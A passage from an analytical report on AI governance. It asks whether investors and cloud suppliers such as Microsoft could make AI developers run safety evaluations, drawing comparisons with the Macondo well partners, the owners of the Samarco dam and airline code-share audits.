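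The CMA investigated because of the events of November 2023. On the 17th the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and Microsoft learned of this less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed that it would employ anyone who came. By the evening of the 21st Altman had his job back and most of the directors were leaving.

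Microsoft had no vote on Altman's removal or return. The CMA judged it "an influential actor, rather than a driver", because OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The board had final authority over OpenAI, including its safety practice. Microsoft, which could offer every OpenAI employee a job, helped to reverse a board decision that its contractual rights gave it no power to overturn.

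That influence affected who ran OpenAI, but nothing public suggests that Microsoft used it to demand a safety test. The CMA was also examining commercial policy, so its finding is weak evidence of how much Microsoft could change OpenAI's testing.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed powerful models before either company released them. In an October 2023 paper for the UK's AI summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and jointly defined the capability thresholds that triggered a review. A model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. The companies' teams documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on adversarial tests and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations.

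OpenAI (2023) added, in its own paper for the summit, that the board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy such models. The board had no say over whether to train them, so a model that was dangerous during training, as some of OpenAI's were in 2026, would have been outside its remit until somebody proposed to deploy it.

On paper, Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board was stronger than most arrangements AI developers have tried since. It combined an agreed threshold with a duty to obtain approval, and it bound a company that was also a competitor. But neither company's 2023 paper describing the board named its members or explained how it voted. By contrast, partners in an oil well usually specify by contract whose votes each decision needs. If the two companies had equal numbers on the board and approval required a majority, each had a veto, but if one could outvote the other, the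 weaker side could only advise.

Little is known about the board's decisions. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for review, and Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, by October 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 on an earlier model, was presumably below the threshold. Microsoft still had a few weeks' notice of the launch, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. By contrast, Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI's non-profit, later said that its board found out about ChatGPT on Twitter.

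OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told them in late 2022 that the joint board had cleared three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that it had cleared only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying so. The joint board's minutes are not public, and there is no publicly known case of it refusing a release.

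After the joint review, Microsoft ran its own review of the finished product, to which it could add safeguards. For the chatbot in its Bing search engine, these included content filters and a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* still describes pre-deployment review and red-teaming, with closer oversight of higher-risk uses. Microsoft does not need OpenAI's agreement to keep a model out of its own products, but doing so would not affect ChatGPT.

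### The test in India

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) then reported signs that users in India had used a similar chatbot months earlier. Semafor quoted Microsoft as saying at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This left open which model Indian users had talked to in late 2022.

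In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, but it is the only source for that timing.

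The account from OpenAI's side comes mostly from people who have left. In the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that people there had more or less completely ignored it. The passage refers loosely to an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft's confirmation concerns GPT-4 in Bing.

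Microsoft's admission about the model and the accounts of named former insiders strongly support the central claim that Microsoft gave an early GPT-4 to users in India before the joint board had approved it. Madhyamam's statement that OpenAI had advised against the test is less certain, though it is consistent with Business Standard's account that Microsoft also launched Bing's chatbot despite OpenAI's warnings. It is not publicly known how many people took part in the Indian test or whether it harmed any of them.

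In this case, OpenAI failed to influence Microsoft. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that has the weights can run a model without asking anyone, so the approval rule depended on Microsoft's willingness to follow it. OpenAI might have protected itself better by handing over the weights only after the board approved a deployment.

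There is also no public sign of a penalty. Kokotajlo said that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider release once it learned of the tests. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so a serious penalty would have hurt OpenAI too. The non-profit's directors had the authority to object, but they could not do so in time because Altman had not told them.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

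In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's stake of about 27% was then worth roughly $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% but appoints the company's directors, so it has much more control than Microsoft. Under commitments made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's safety committee also kept its power to halt a release. The terms the companies announced gave Microsoft no comparable power.

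Microsoft has two kinds of access to OpenAI's technology. Its licence to models and products runs through 2032 and includes models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement didn't define. Its access to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, was to end in 2030 or when AGI arrived, whichever came first. That research also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Microsoft could therefore have rights to systems that no outside tester has seen, and it has the staff to test them. But the announced terms don't oblige OpenAI to act on what Microsoft finds.

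The agreement also changed who decides when AGI has arrived. Previously, OpenAI's board could declare it alone and so cut Microsoft off from later technology. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

A panel that decides whether a model is AGI resembles a third-party evaluator, since it judges how capable the model is and its verdict has consequences, but those consequences are commercial. A finding of AGI would have ended certain payments and exclusive rights without requiring any extra safeguards. A model may also help with cyber attacks or biological weapons long before any panel would call it AGI.

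Both companies gained freedom to act without each other. Microsoft may pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, but a limit on computing power applies if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI has declared AGI. OpenAI may develop some products with third parties and publish the weights of models that meet "requisite capability criteria". These criteria could work as a safety rule, but the companies have not explained them.

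The amendment of April 2026 loosened the partnership further. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's products will still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities", but OpenAI may now sell all of them through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) puts the share at 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC, and notes that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The announcement mentions neither the expert panel nor the Deployment Safety Board. The panel may still matter for Microsoft's access to research, and the board's current role is unknown.

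The table separates the commercial purpose of Microsoft's rights from the use it could make of them for safety.

| Right | Commercial purpose | Possible use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Build and sell products | Run its own tests, without power to make OpenAI respond |
| First shipment on Azure | Attract cloud customers | Review a model before hosting it, though OpenAI may sell it elsewhere |
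| Shareholding | Profit from OpenAI's growth | Press for better testing, without appointing directors |
| Choice of models for its own products | Protect its brand and customers | Refuse or restrict a model there |
| Deployment Safety Board | None | Approve or refuse deployments above a threshold, if the board still operates |

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google and Amazon have both invested billions in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. The CMA also examined these partnerships and closed both cases, but for different reasons. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It had closed the Amazon case two months earlier because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small for a merger review. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, and its decision is not evidence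 that Amazon lacks it.

Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to court documents reported by The New York Times in March 2025. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, has the power to elect most of the company's board. An investor that wanted stricter tests at Anthropic would have to persuade the company or use its position as a supplier.

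In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the contracts behind all three partnerships. The investors had obtained shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue. The developers had committed to spending a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some contracts also limited the developers' work with competing clouds and gave investors access to sensitive technical and business information and a right to be consulted on important decisions.

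An investor's right to be consulted could cover a decision to release a risky model, and the technical information it receives could include test results. But the investors negotiated these terms to protect their money and market position, and the staff were concerned about competition. Information that helps an investor judge a developer's safety could also help the investor build a rival model.

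### Whether a supplier can demand safety evaluations

A cloud company could in principle make safety evaluations a condition of its contract with a developer. It could withhold computing power for training until the developer had tested an earlier version, so the condition would apply before a dangerous model existed. It could also refuse to sell a finished model without a satisfactory report, though the developer could still use the model internally.

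Distributors can add safeguards to models they did not build. When Microsoft offered Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, on Azure, it turned on its own content filter by default. The filter protected Azure customers but not people who got the model elsewhere.

A cloud company's conditions have more influence over a developer that cannot easily replace it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a required evaluation would delay a release by one month and cost the developer $400 million in lost sales. If one cloud company supplies all the developer's capacity and replacing it would take six months, refusing the evaluation would cost $2.4 billion, so the developer will accept the delay. If other suppliers already provide three quarters of the capacity and the developer can replace the rest in two months, refusing would cost about a quarter of its sales for two months, or $200 million, so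 it will probably refuse and switch suppliers.

OpenAI has moved from something like the first position towards the second. By the April 2026 amendment, it had a contract for Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity based on Amazon's chips. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would distribute OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. If Microsoft would not go to court over its own commercial rights, a threat to cut OpenAI off over a missing safety test would be hard to believe.

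Microsoft would also lose money if it demanded that OpenAI delay a release. At a 20% share of revenue, a delay that cost OpenAI $400 million in sales would cost Microsoft $80 million in payments, in addition to lost cloud business. Because the payments are capped, a short delay would only postpone the money if OpenAI would still reach the cap before 2030. Microsoft's shareholding gives it mixed incentives, since a late release would lower the value of its stake, but so would a serious accident.

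The evidence that suppliers can require evaluations is thin. The CMA found that control of computing power gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI's commercial decisions. The Deployment Safety Board shows that a developer will let a partner it depends on share approval of its releases. Neither shows that Microsoft ever made OpenAI run a test it would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI presented its 2026 training pauses as its own decisions, not as responses to a supplier.

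Stronger evidence for the claim would be a contract that made computing power or hosting conditional on a named evaluation, and a case in which the supplier enforced it. The claim would look much weaker if a supplier had demanded a test, the developer had refused, and service had continued or moved to another cloud. No case of either kind appears to be public. The Indian test counts only slightly against the claim, because the supplier was the one that avoided the review.

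The best opportunity for a shared standard may come from cloud companies that have ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and made plans to invest in OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. If either cloud company asked both developers for the same evaluation, it would create a common standard without any agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Airlines already make some commercial partnerships conditional on a safety audit. A cloud company that set such a condition alone could lose customers to a less demanding competitor, and if the large cloud companies agreed to set it, they would face antitrust questions of their own.

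## Partners who do not run the operation: the Macondo well and the Samarco dam

Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI without a seat on its board. Oil and mining companies have held similar positions for much longer, because a deepwater well or large mine often costs more than one company wants to risk.

The minority partners in the Macondo well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had a right to a great deal of information but almost no power to act on it. Samarco, a Brazilian iron ore mine whose waste dam collapsed in 2015, had two equal owners with both information and power. An English court has since held one of them liable for the collapse.

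### What BP's partners could see

BP won the Macondo lease in 2008 and later brought in two partners, according to an order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. BP kept 65% and was the operator. Anadarko, an American oil company, held 25% through two companies, and MOEX, part of Japan's Mitsui group, held 10%. Anadarko joined the operating agreement in December 2009, about four months before the blowout.

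On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and more than 4 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. Investigators found that BP's supervisors and the rig crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the cement was not sealing the well.

The contract, *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009), entitled both partners to detailed information. On working days, BP had to send them a report within eight hours on the previous day's drilling, including any difficulties. A partner could receive the data in real time if BP did, provided the partner had rights to use the same computer system and paid the extra cost. Partners could also ask for other information that BP had acquired for them. With 48 hours' notice, they could visit the rig and inspect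 the work and the records, as long as they didn't unreasonably interfere. A partner's engineers could therefore, in principle, watch the well's pressure almost as closely as BP's engineers on shore.

### What they could decide

BP had the exclusive right to run the work, and its partners could direct BP only on matters for which the agreement required a vote or unanimous consent. The table shows who had to agree to the main decisions on an exploratory well like Macondo.

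| Decision | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Drill the well | Partners with at least 10% between them; each chose whether to take part and pay |
| Change the plan before drilling | Every partner taking part |
| Change the plan during drilling, for safety or good practice | BP alone, within the scope of the approved plan and budget |
| Spend more than 10% over budget | Partners with at least 10% between them; each chose whether to keep paying |
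| Abandon the well because of technical trouble | BP alone |
| Stop drilling early for another reason | Every partner taking part |
| Remove BP as operator for cause | The other partners, by vote |

Partners could veto changes to the plan only until drilling began, which was when unexpected problems became likely. Refusing to pay for an overrun would not have stopped the work either. BP's 65% share was far above the 10% needed to approve the extra spending, so a partner that refused would have dropped out and given up some of its rights or future income while BP carried on.

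Removing BP as operator would have taken far too long. With BP excluded, Anadarko held 71% of the votes (25 of the remaining 35 percentage points), so it could have decided the matter by itself, but it needed a cause. The causes most relevant to safety were a final ruling that BP had committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a substantial breach of contract that BP had not begun to fix within 30 days of a written warning. Removal would then normally have taken effect at least 90 days later. Carl Barbier, the federal judge who heard the Macondo case, did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014, more than four years after the blowout.

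If an Anadarko engineer had noticed an abnormal pressure reading on the afternoon of 20 April, the engineer could have telephoned BP. Anadarko could also have called an emergency meeting, chaired by BP, but neither the engineer nor the company could have ordered the crew to stop. The agreement obliged BP to share what it knew with its partners, but it gave them no power to intervene and described BP as an independent contractor outside their control.

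For similar reasons, access to data did not create a legal duty to act. Barbier decided that Anadarko "had no legal duty to intervene in the well", so it could not have been negligent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Judge bars Anadarko e-mails as evidence in Macondo blowout hearing*. He also refused to let the US Justice Department use Anadarko's internal e-mails to argue for a heavy penalty. It would be harsh to blame a partner for failing to stop work that it had no power to stop, but the ruling also gives such a partner little legal incentive to study the data carefully.

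### Counting the votes that matter

Even where partners can vote, their influence may be very different from their share of ownership. One way to measure influence is to list every coalition, meaning every group of partners that might support a proposal, and count the coalitions that win with a given partner but lose without it. Each of these is called a swing for that partner. A partner's Banzhaf index is its share of all the partners' swings.

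With Anadarko's two companies counted as one, the three partners can form seven coalitions. BP alone has 65% of the votes, Anadarko 25% and MOEX 10%. BP and Anadarko together have 90%, BP and MOEX 75%, Anadarko and MOEX 35%, and all three 100%. The table applies four invented pass marks to these totals.

| Pass mark | Winning coalitions | BP's swings | Anadarko's swings | MOEX's swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
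| More than 50% | BP alone, and any coalition with BP | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | BP and Anadarko; BP and MOEX; all three | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | BP and Anadarko; all three | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unanimity | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, if a proposal needs 70% to pass, BP and MOEX can pass it together with 75%. Without MOEX, BP has only 65% and the proposal fails, so MOEX has a swing. When all three partners vote in favour, MOEX has no swing, because the proposal would still pass with 90% without it.

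Ownership is the same throughout the table, but influence changes with the pass mark. At a pass mark of 70%, Anadarko has the same number of swings as MOEX, although it owns two and a half times as much. At 80%, Anadarko has as many as BP, and MOEX has none. A small investor may therefore gain more influence by negotiating a different pass mark than by buying more shares.

Under the actual agreement, an ordinary vote passed if two or more partners holding at least 50% between them supported it. BP's share met the 50% threshold, but BP still needed the support of either Anadarko or MOEX. Those two could not pass a proposal without BP, but they could block one by opposing it together. The swings are therefore 3, 1 and 1, as at 70%.

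The count treats every coalition as equally likely. Partners that all want oil quickly will often vote the same way, so one partner's vote may rarely be decisive. A swing also measures the power to block a proposal, so its effect depends on whether the contract requires a vote to stop or a vote to continue. Stopping early for a reason other than technical trouble required unanimity, so MOEX could have blocked such a stop but could not have ordered one. If the contract had required unanimous consent to continue after a failed pressure test, MOEX could have halted the rig with its 10% stake. Neither rule would have helped on 20 April unless someone had recognised that the test had failed.

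### What the partners paid

Under the agreement, each partner had to reimburse BP for its share of the costs. BP was liable for its partners' losses only if it had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. After the blowout, BP and its partners disputed who should pay. MOEX settled with BP for about $1.07 billion in May 2011. In October, BP (2011) announced that Anadarko would pay it $4 billion, with neither company admitting liability. Both partners settled before Barbier ruled on BP's negligence.

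They also faced penalties under the Clean Water Act, a US pollution law that can penalise the owners of a leaking well even if they did nothing wrong. BP and Anadarko argued that the oil had escaped through failed equipment on Transocean's rig. An appeals court rejected this argument and held them liable as the well's co-owners, according to Insurance Journal's *BP, Andarko Must Face Fines for Gulf Oil Spill* (2014). Barbier later ordered Anadarko to pay $159.5 million. MOEX had already settled with the government for $90 million.

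Anadarko therefore paid almost $4.2 billion in all, although Offshore Technology reports that the court had found it played no part in the decisions that caused the blowout. It was liable because of its ownership and contract. A company that can lose this much through a partner's mistake has good reason to ask for more than data before it signs an agreement.

### Samarco's owners and their board

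On 5 November 2015, the Fundão dam at Samarco's mine in south-eastern Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The waste killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and flowed more than 600 kilometres to the Atlantic. Samarco owned and operated the dam. The mining companies BHP and Vale each owned half of Samarco. BHP held its half through a Brazilian holding company that had no employees in 2012. BHP's *The response to Samarco's Fundão tailings dam failure* (2024) describes Samarco as "independently managed and operated".

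*Município de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited and BHP Group Limited* (2025), a High Court judgment, gives the fullest account of how the venture worked. Each owner appointed two of the four voting directors, plus two alternates who voted only when a voting director was absent. The board chose and dismissed Samarco's chief executive and approved the budget, the mining plan and any expansion. The shareholders' agreement required 60% approval for some matters and 80% for others, but with two equal owners, any threshold above 50% meant that both had to agree.

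A proposal normally failed if the owners disagreed, but the agreement made some exceptions. An independent expert would settle technical disagreements. If the owners deadlocked over expanding the mine, the expansion would go ahead, provided that funding and certain other conditions were met. An owner that thought an expansion unsafe could therefore have been overruled, unless it could persuade the expert that its objection was technical.

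Nothing in the judgment's account of board meetings suggests that the owners ever needed these rules. In April 2011 the board approved a project to raise production from 22 million to 30.5 million tonnes of iron ore pellets a year, which also increased the waste going into the dam. Christopher Campbell, a BHP executive who attended board meetings as an alternate, could not recall any vote on which the directors disagreed. BHP's managers met before each board meeting, and the senior representatives of BHP and Vale also discussed the agenda with each other.

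The owners' influence extended well below the board. Three committees covered finance and strategy, pay, and operations, and each typically had two members from each owner and three from Samarco. Sub-committees dealt with subjects such as capital projects and technical questions. Samarco's executives were supposed to be independent, but the owners replaced the chief executive in 2011. A BHP executive wrote that he and his counterpart at Vale had divided the successor's tasks into "things we require" and "things we recommend".

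### What the owners knew about the dam

Samarco built the dam by the upstream method, which raises the wall in steps on top of waste deposited earlier. The waste must stay well drained, because saturated sand can liquefy, or suddenly behave like a liquid. In April 2009, soon after large-scale filling began, water carrying fine particles broke out of the slope. Engineers found serious construction faults in the drains, which Samarco then sealed and replaced with a different system.

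In 2012 Samarco moved part of the dam's crest back to avoid loading a damaged drainage tunnel. It worked from a preliminary sketch and did not prepare a proper design or consult the dam's designer. Seepage, standing water or cracks appeared in that area in March, June, November and December 2013. By January 2014 a board of outside experts had noted that the main replacement drain was no longer enough.

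BHP had several ways of learning about these problems. One of its managers in Brazil was responsible for tracking five controls against a dam failure, including the dam's design, its monitoring and the work of that expert board. He visited the dam and recorded measurements. Another BHP manager was responsible for the overall risk, which BHP listed as "Failure of Samarco Tailings Dam". Samarco had no internal audit team and relied on BHP and Vale for internal audits. Vale had similar seats on the board and committees, and put waste from its Alegria mine behind the dam.

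Until 2013, BHP's iron ore business mostly copied Samarco's risk reports into its own register, but then it began to make its own assessments. In June 2013, a BHP risk manager pointed out that the dam-failure risk was now rated "Requires Significant Improvement". He asked whether the rating and the plans to reduce the risk were right, and added that a study of a possible collapse suggested many more deaths than expected.

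BHP's scoring method could also make an unlikely catastrophe look manageable. It multiplied a severity score, from 1 to 1,000, by a likelihood score, from 0.03 for "very rare" to 10 for "almost certain", and treated any result of 90 or more as a material risk. An event with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood would score only 1,000 × 0.03 = 30. BHP had a separate test that counted a risk as material if it could plausibly cost $250 million or more with no effective controls in place. But the multiplied score assumed that the controls were reasonably effective, so if the drains were failing, both the likelihood score and the result were wrong.

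### Why the High Court held BHP liable

More than 600,000 claimants, including residents, businesses and Brazilian municipalities, sued BHP in England, where one of its two parent companies was listed on the stock market when the dam collapsed. In November 2025 the court ruled that, under Brazilian law, BHP was strictly liable as a polluter, which does not require proof of fault, and also liable for its own negligence.

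The negligence finding depended partly on whether BHP could have foreseen the collapse. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group UK*, the judge found that liquefaction caused the collapse and that the industry already knew of this danger. She considered it imprudent to keep raising the dam without a proper written stability analysis, given the clear signs of deterioration. Following established principles for such dams could have prevented the disaster.

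BHP argued that it was not strictly liable because it had acted only as a shareholder. Samarco had its own large project teams, and BHP said that trying to influence or monitor their safety work did not amount to control. Both sides accepted that having and using a controlling shareholder's power was not enough on its own to make BHP liable.

The judge said that a shareholder that votes only on strategy, executives' pay and dividends would probably not be responsible for the company's activities, but one that uses its power over detailed business decisions and operations could be. BHP's people took part at every level, from the board to technical sub-committees, and reported to managers in BHP's iron ore business. BHP also sent Samarco monthly lists of deadlines on subjects including production, risk and critical incidents. The judge concluded that BHP and Vale together controlled Samarco,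 and Hill Dickinson's *English High Court holds BHP liable for Brazilian environmental law breach* reports that she described them as its "directing mind".

BHP's own safety work counted against it. The judge found that BHP had assumed responsibility for assessing, controlling and reducing Samarco's risks, including through its audits. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should look less closely at ventures it does not run.

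The evidence that BHP controlled Samarco included its power over appointments, budgets and expansion, as well as its audits and risk reviews. A company that kept those powers but stopped its audits might still be liable, and would be less likely to prevent an accident. Anadarko, which had access to data but no comparable power, was not found negligent. A company worried about liability would do better to keep monitoring safety, secure a clear power to act on serious findings, and use it.

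The judgment may not apply far beyond this case. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses that the court applied Brazilian law to Brazilian facts, and Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark £36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* (2025) leaves open whether English law would give the same result. Brazilian environmental law is unusually demanding because each polluter is liable for the whole loss, however small its contribution, and must then recover the others' shares from them.

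### The appeals and the bill

In January 2026, the High Court trial judge refused BHP permission to appeal on liability (*Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, 2026). BHP then asked the Court of Appeal for permission, arguing mainly that the judge had failed to engage with its case. The Court of Appeal counted as many as 14 points on which BHP made this complaint (*Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, 2026). Because English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, BHP also had to overcome the strong presumption in favour of a trial judge's factual findings.

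On 6 May the court refused BHP permission to appeal, as Reuters' *BHP can't appeal UK judgment over 2015 Brazil dam collapse* (2026) reported. Such a refusal is normally final. The Northern Miner's *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling* reports that the judges found "ample evidence" for the liability ruling. A further trial, from the second half of 2027 into 2028, will consider the amount of damages and other remaining issues. By January 2026 the two sides' legal costs had passed £300 million.

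In July 2024, BHP and Vale agreed to each pay half of any claims in England, the Netherlands and Brazil, according to Alliance News' *BHP, Vale agree to cover potential Fundao dam claims in UK*. BHP's *Samarco Reparations* describes a separate October 2024 agreement with Brazilian authorities, and the High Court put the estimated cost of repair and compensation at more than $30 billion.

### Contract terms for a venture run by someone else

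Companies that join a venture they will not run can negotiate protections. The table lists six common ones, with examples from the two contracts.

| Term | What it can do | At Macondo or Samarco |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved matters | Stop a decision that lacks a named partner's consent | Macondo's partners had to approve changes to the plan, but only before drilling |
| Audit rights | Check the operator's reports against its records and equipment | BHP and Vale audited Samarco; BHP tracked the repairs that managers promised |
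| Seconded staff | Put the partner's own people inside the operation | Macondo's joint teams were for planning production after a discovery, not for exploratory drilling |
| Safety committee | Bring warnings to all the partners regularly | Samarco had a risks sub-committee from spring 2014 |
| Stop-work right | Halt dangerous work before the partners agree on its cause | BP could refuse work it thought unsafe; its partners had no matching right to halt BP |
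| Removal of the operator | Replace a partner that repeatedly fails | Macondo required proof of serious fault; Samarco's board could dismiss executives |

Reserved matters usually cover money, such as budgets and large contracts, but they could cover safety too. If Samarco had needed a written stability analysis and both owners' approval for any change to the dam's shape, it could not have moved the crest in 2012 based on a sketch. The list of reserved matters has to be short and precise, because an operator that needs consent for routine work may delay urgent repairs.

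Audits are most useful when somebody must act on them. BHP's auditors gave each finding one of three priorities, the highest of which called for immediate action. Samarco's managers then had to assign each remedy to a person and set a date for it. But production can continue while repairs are overdue, so a stronger contract could require the operator to stop raising a dam until an independent engineer confirmed that the most serious faults had been fixed.

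Seconded staff must satisfy two employers. BHP chose its people on Samarco's committees, and they answered to BHP. This helped BHP's managers follow the venture, but it also helped the claimants prove control. A contract should specify whom secondees must tell about a danger and forbid either company from punishing them for doing so.

A committee can bring the partners' experts together, but it might do no more than talk. Samarco's risks sub-committee, whose remit was to discuss and oversee risk management, had existed for about a year and a half when the dam collapsed. A contract can give a committee more formal authority. The *Unitization and Unit Operating Agreement* for the Jubilee oilfield off Ghana, for example, has a separate article on its operating committee. A safety committee would need similar authority, or a direct route to the board, to do more than discuss risks.

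A stop-work right is the only term in the table designed for a danger that develops within hours. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon could already stop unsafe work, but the people who misread the pressure test saw no reason to. A partner watching from shore might have judged the result differently. The right would therefore work best with a written trigger, such as two conflicting pressure readings, so that nobody has to persuade the others before work stops.

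The contract must also settle who pays for a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-day halt costs $2 million and a blowout would cost the partners $40 billion. If they share both costs in proportion to ownership, halting is worthwhile for each of them when it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a blowout. If MOEX had to pay for the whole halt because it raised the alarm, it would compare $2 million with its 10% share of the loss, $4 billion, and halting would be worthwhile for it only if that chance exceeded 1 in 2,000. Making the objector pay would therefore discourage many sensible halts.

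Removal works much more slowly, so it is mainly useful against an operator with a long record of poor safety. The threat would be more credible if partners could remove an operator for repeated audit failures without waiting for a final court ruling. The partners would also need someone able to take over. Anadarko could have taken part in a vote to remove BP, but MOEX would have struggled to drill the well if both larger companies had left.

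### What BHP changed, and whether it worked

In October 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that BHP was putting all the ventures it does not run under one executive, the head of its minerals business in the Americas. After a review of governance, BHP created two dedicated teams in 2021. According to BHP's *Non-operated joint ventures*, their purpose is to maximise returns sustainably and manage the risks of its investments in Samarco, Antamina and Resolution. Each team is a single point of contact for the partners and the operating company.

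Under a job description published by BHP, the postholder makes sure that systems exist to identify, monitor and verify Samarco's most serious risks, and needs "sophisticated and robust influence skills" to persuade the operator to adopt best practice. These duties give BHP better information and a clearer person to hold responsible, but they don't by themselves give it a new power to stop work. BHP says its global safety rules set minimum requirements only for the operations it runs. But Samarco had voluntarily adopted BHP's risk standards from 2008, seven years before the dam collapsed.

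No public study appears to compare safety in BHP's non-operated ventures before and after these changes. Such a study would be difficult because three ventures could go many years without a catastrophic failure under either system. Researchers could tell sooner whether the new teams had made a difference by tracking more frequent events, such as overdue repairs, serious audit findings or near misses, but BHP would have to publish that data for each venture.

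The physical changes at Samarco are better evidence. The mine stopped production after the collapse and restarted only in December 2020, at a fraction of its former capacity. BHP reports that Samarco now operates without a tailings dam, so new waste no longer adds to the hazard that killed people in 2015. Brazilian regulators had to approve the restart, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from BHP's influence.

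Vale's later experience shows that controlling an operation does not guarantee good safety practice. In January 2019 another waste dam, at Brumadinho, about 100 kilometres from Fundão, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale owned and ran that mine alone, so it did not need a partner's consent to inspect the dam, repair it or move workers out of its path.

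## Airlines that audit their partners

An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights has no authority over how the partner flies them, just as Anadarko could not order BP to stop work on the Macondo well. But the airline can stop selling those seats at any time.

In code-sharing, one airline puts its flight code on another airline's flight and sells tickets for it. A passenger who books with Delta may board an aircraft that Korean Air owns, maintains and flies. Delta gains a destination without buying a plane, but it puts its name on a flight whose crew it doesn't train. Eight US airlines sold about 6.5 million tickets for travel on foreign partners in 2004, according to *Aviation Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

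Code-sharing between US and foreign airlines grew quickly in the 1990s. *Aviation Safety Under International Code Share Agreements* (1999), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, counted 53 agreements in 1994 and 196 in May 1999. Agreements with Asian airlines rose from 10 to 50, although accident rates in Asia were about four times the American rate. In September 1998, Swissair Flight 111, which was also a Delta code-share, crashed off Nova Scotia and killed all 229 people on board.

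The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had little power over US airlines' foreign partners. It could not inspect foreign aircraft that never entered the United States, and an international agreement required it to accept certificates from an airline's home country. A US airline could demand more by contract. One airline required its partners to meet standards equivalent to the FAA's, and checked whether they had a collision-warning system that international rules did not require.

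### Korean Air loses its partners

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Korean Air Says It’s on Safe Path to Recovery*. The inspector general later counted 11 accidents at Korean Air in nine years and six at its US partner, which flew about four times as many passenger miles. Korean Air's accident rate per passenger mile was about seven times its partner's. The counts are small, and comparing accidents per flight would be better because many happen near take-off or landing. The gap still justified a closer look, but the government's approval process required nothing from either airline about Korean Air's safety.

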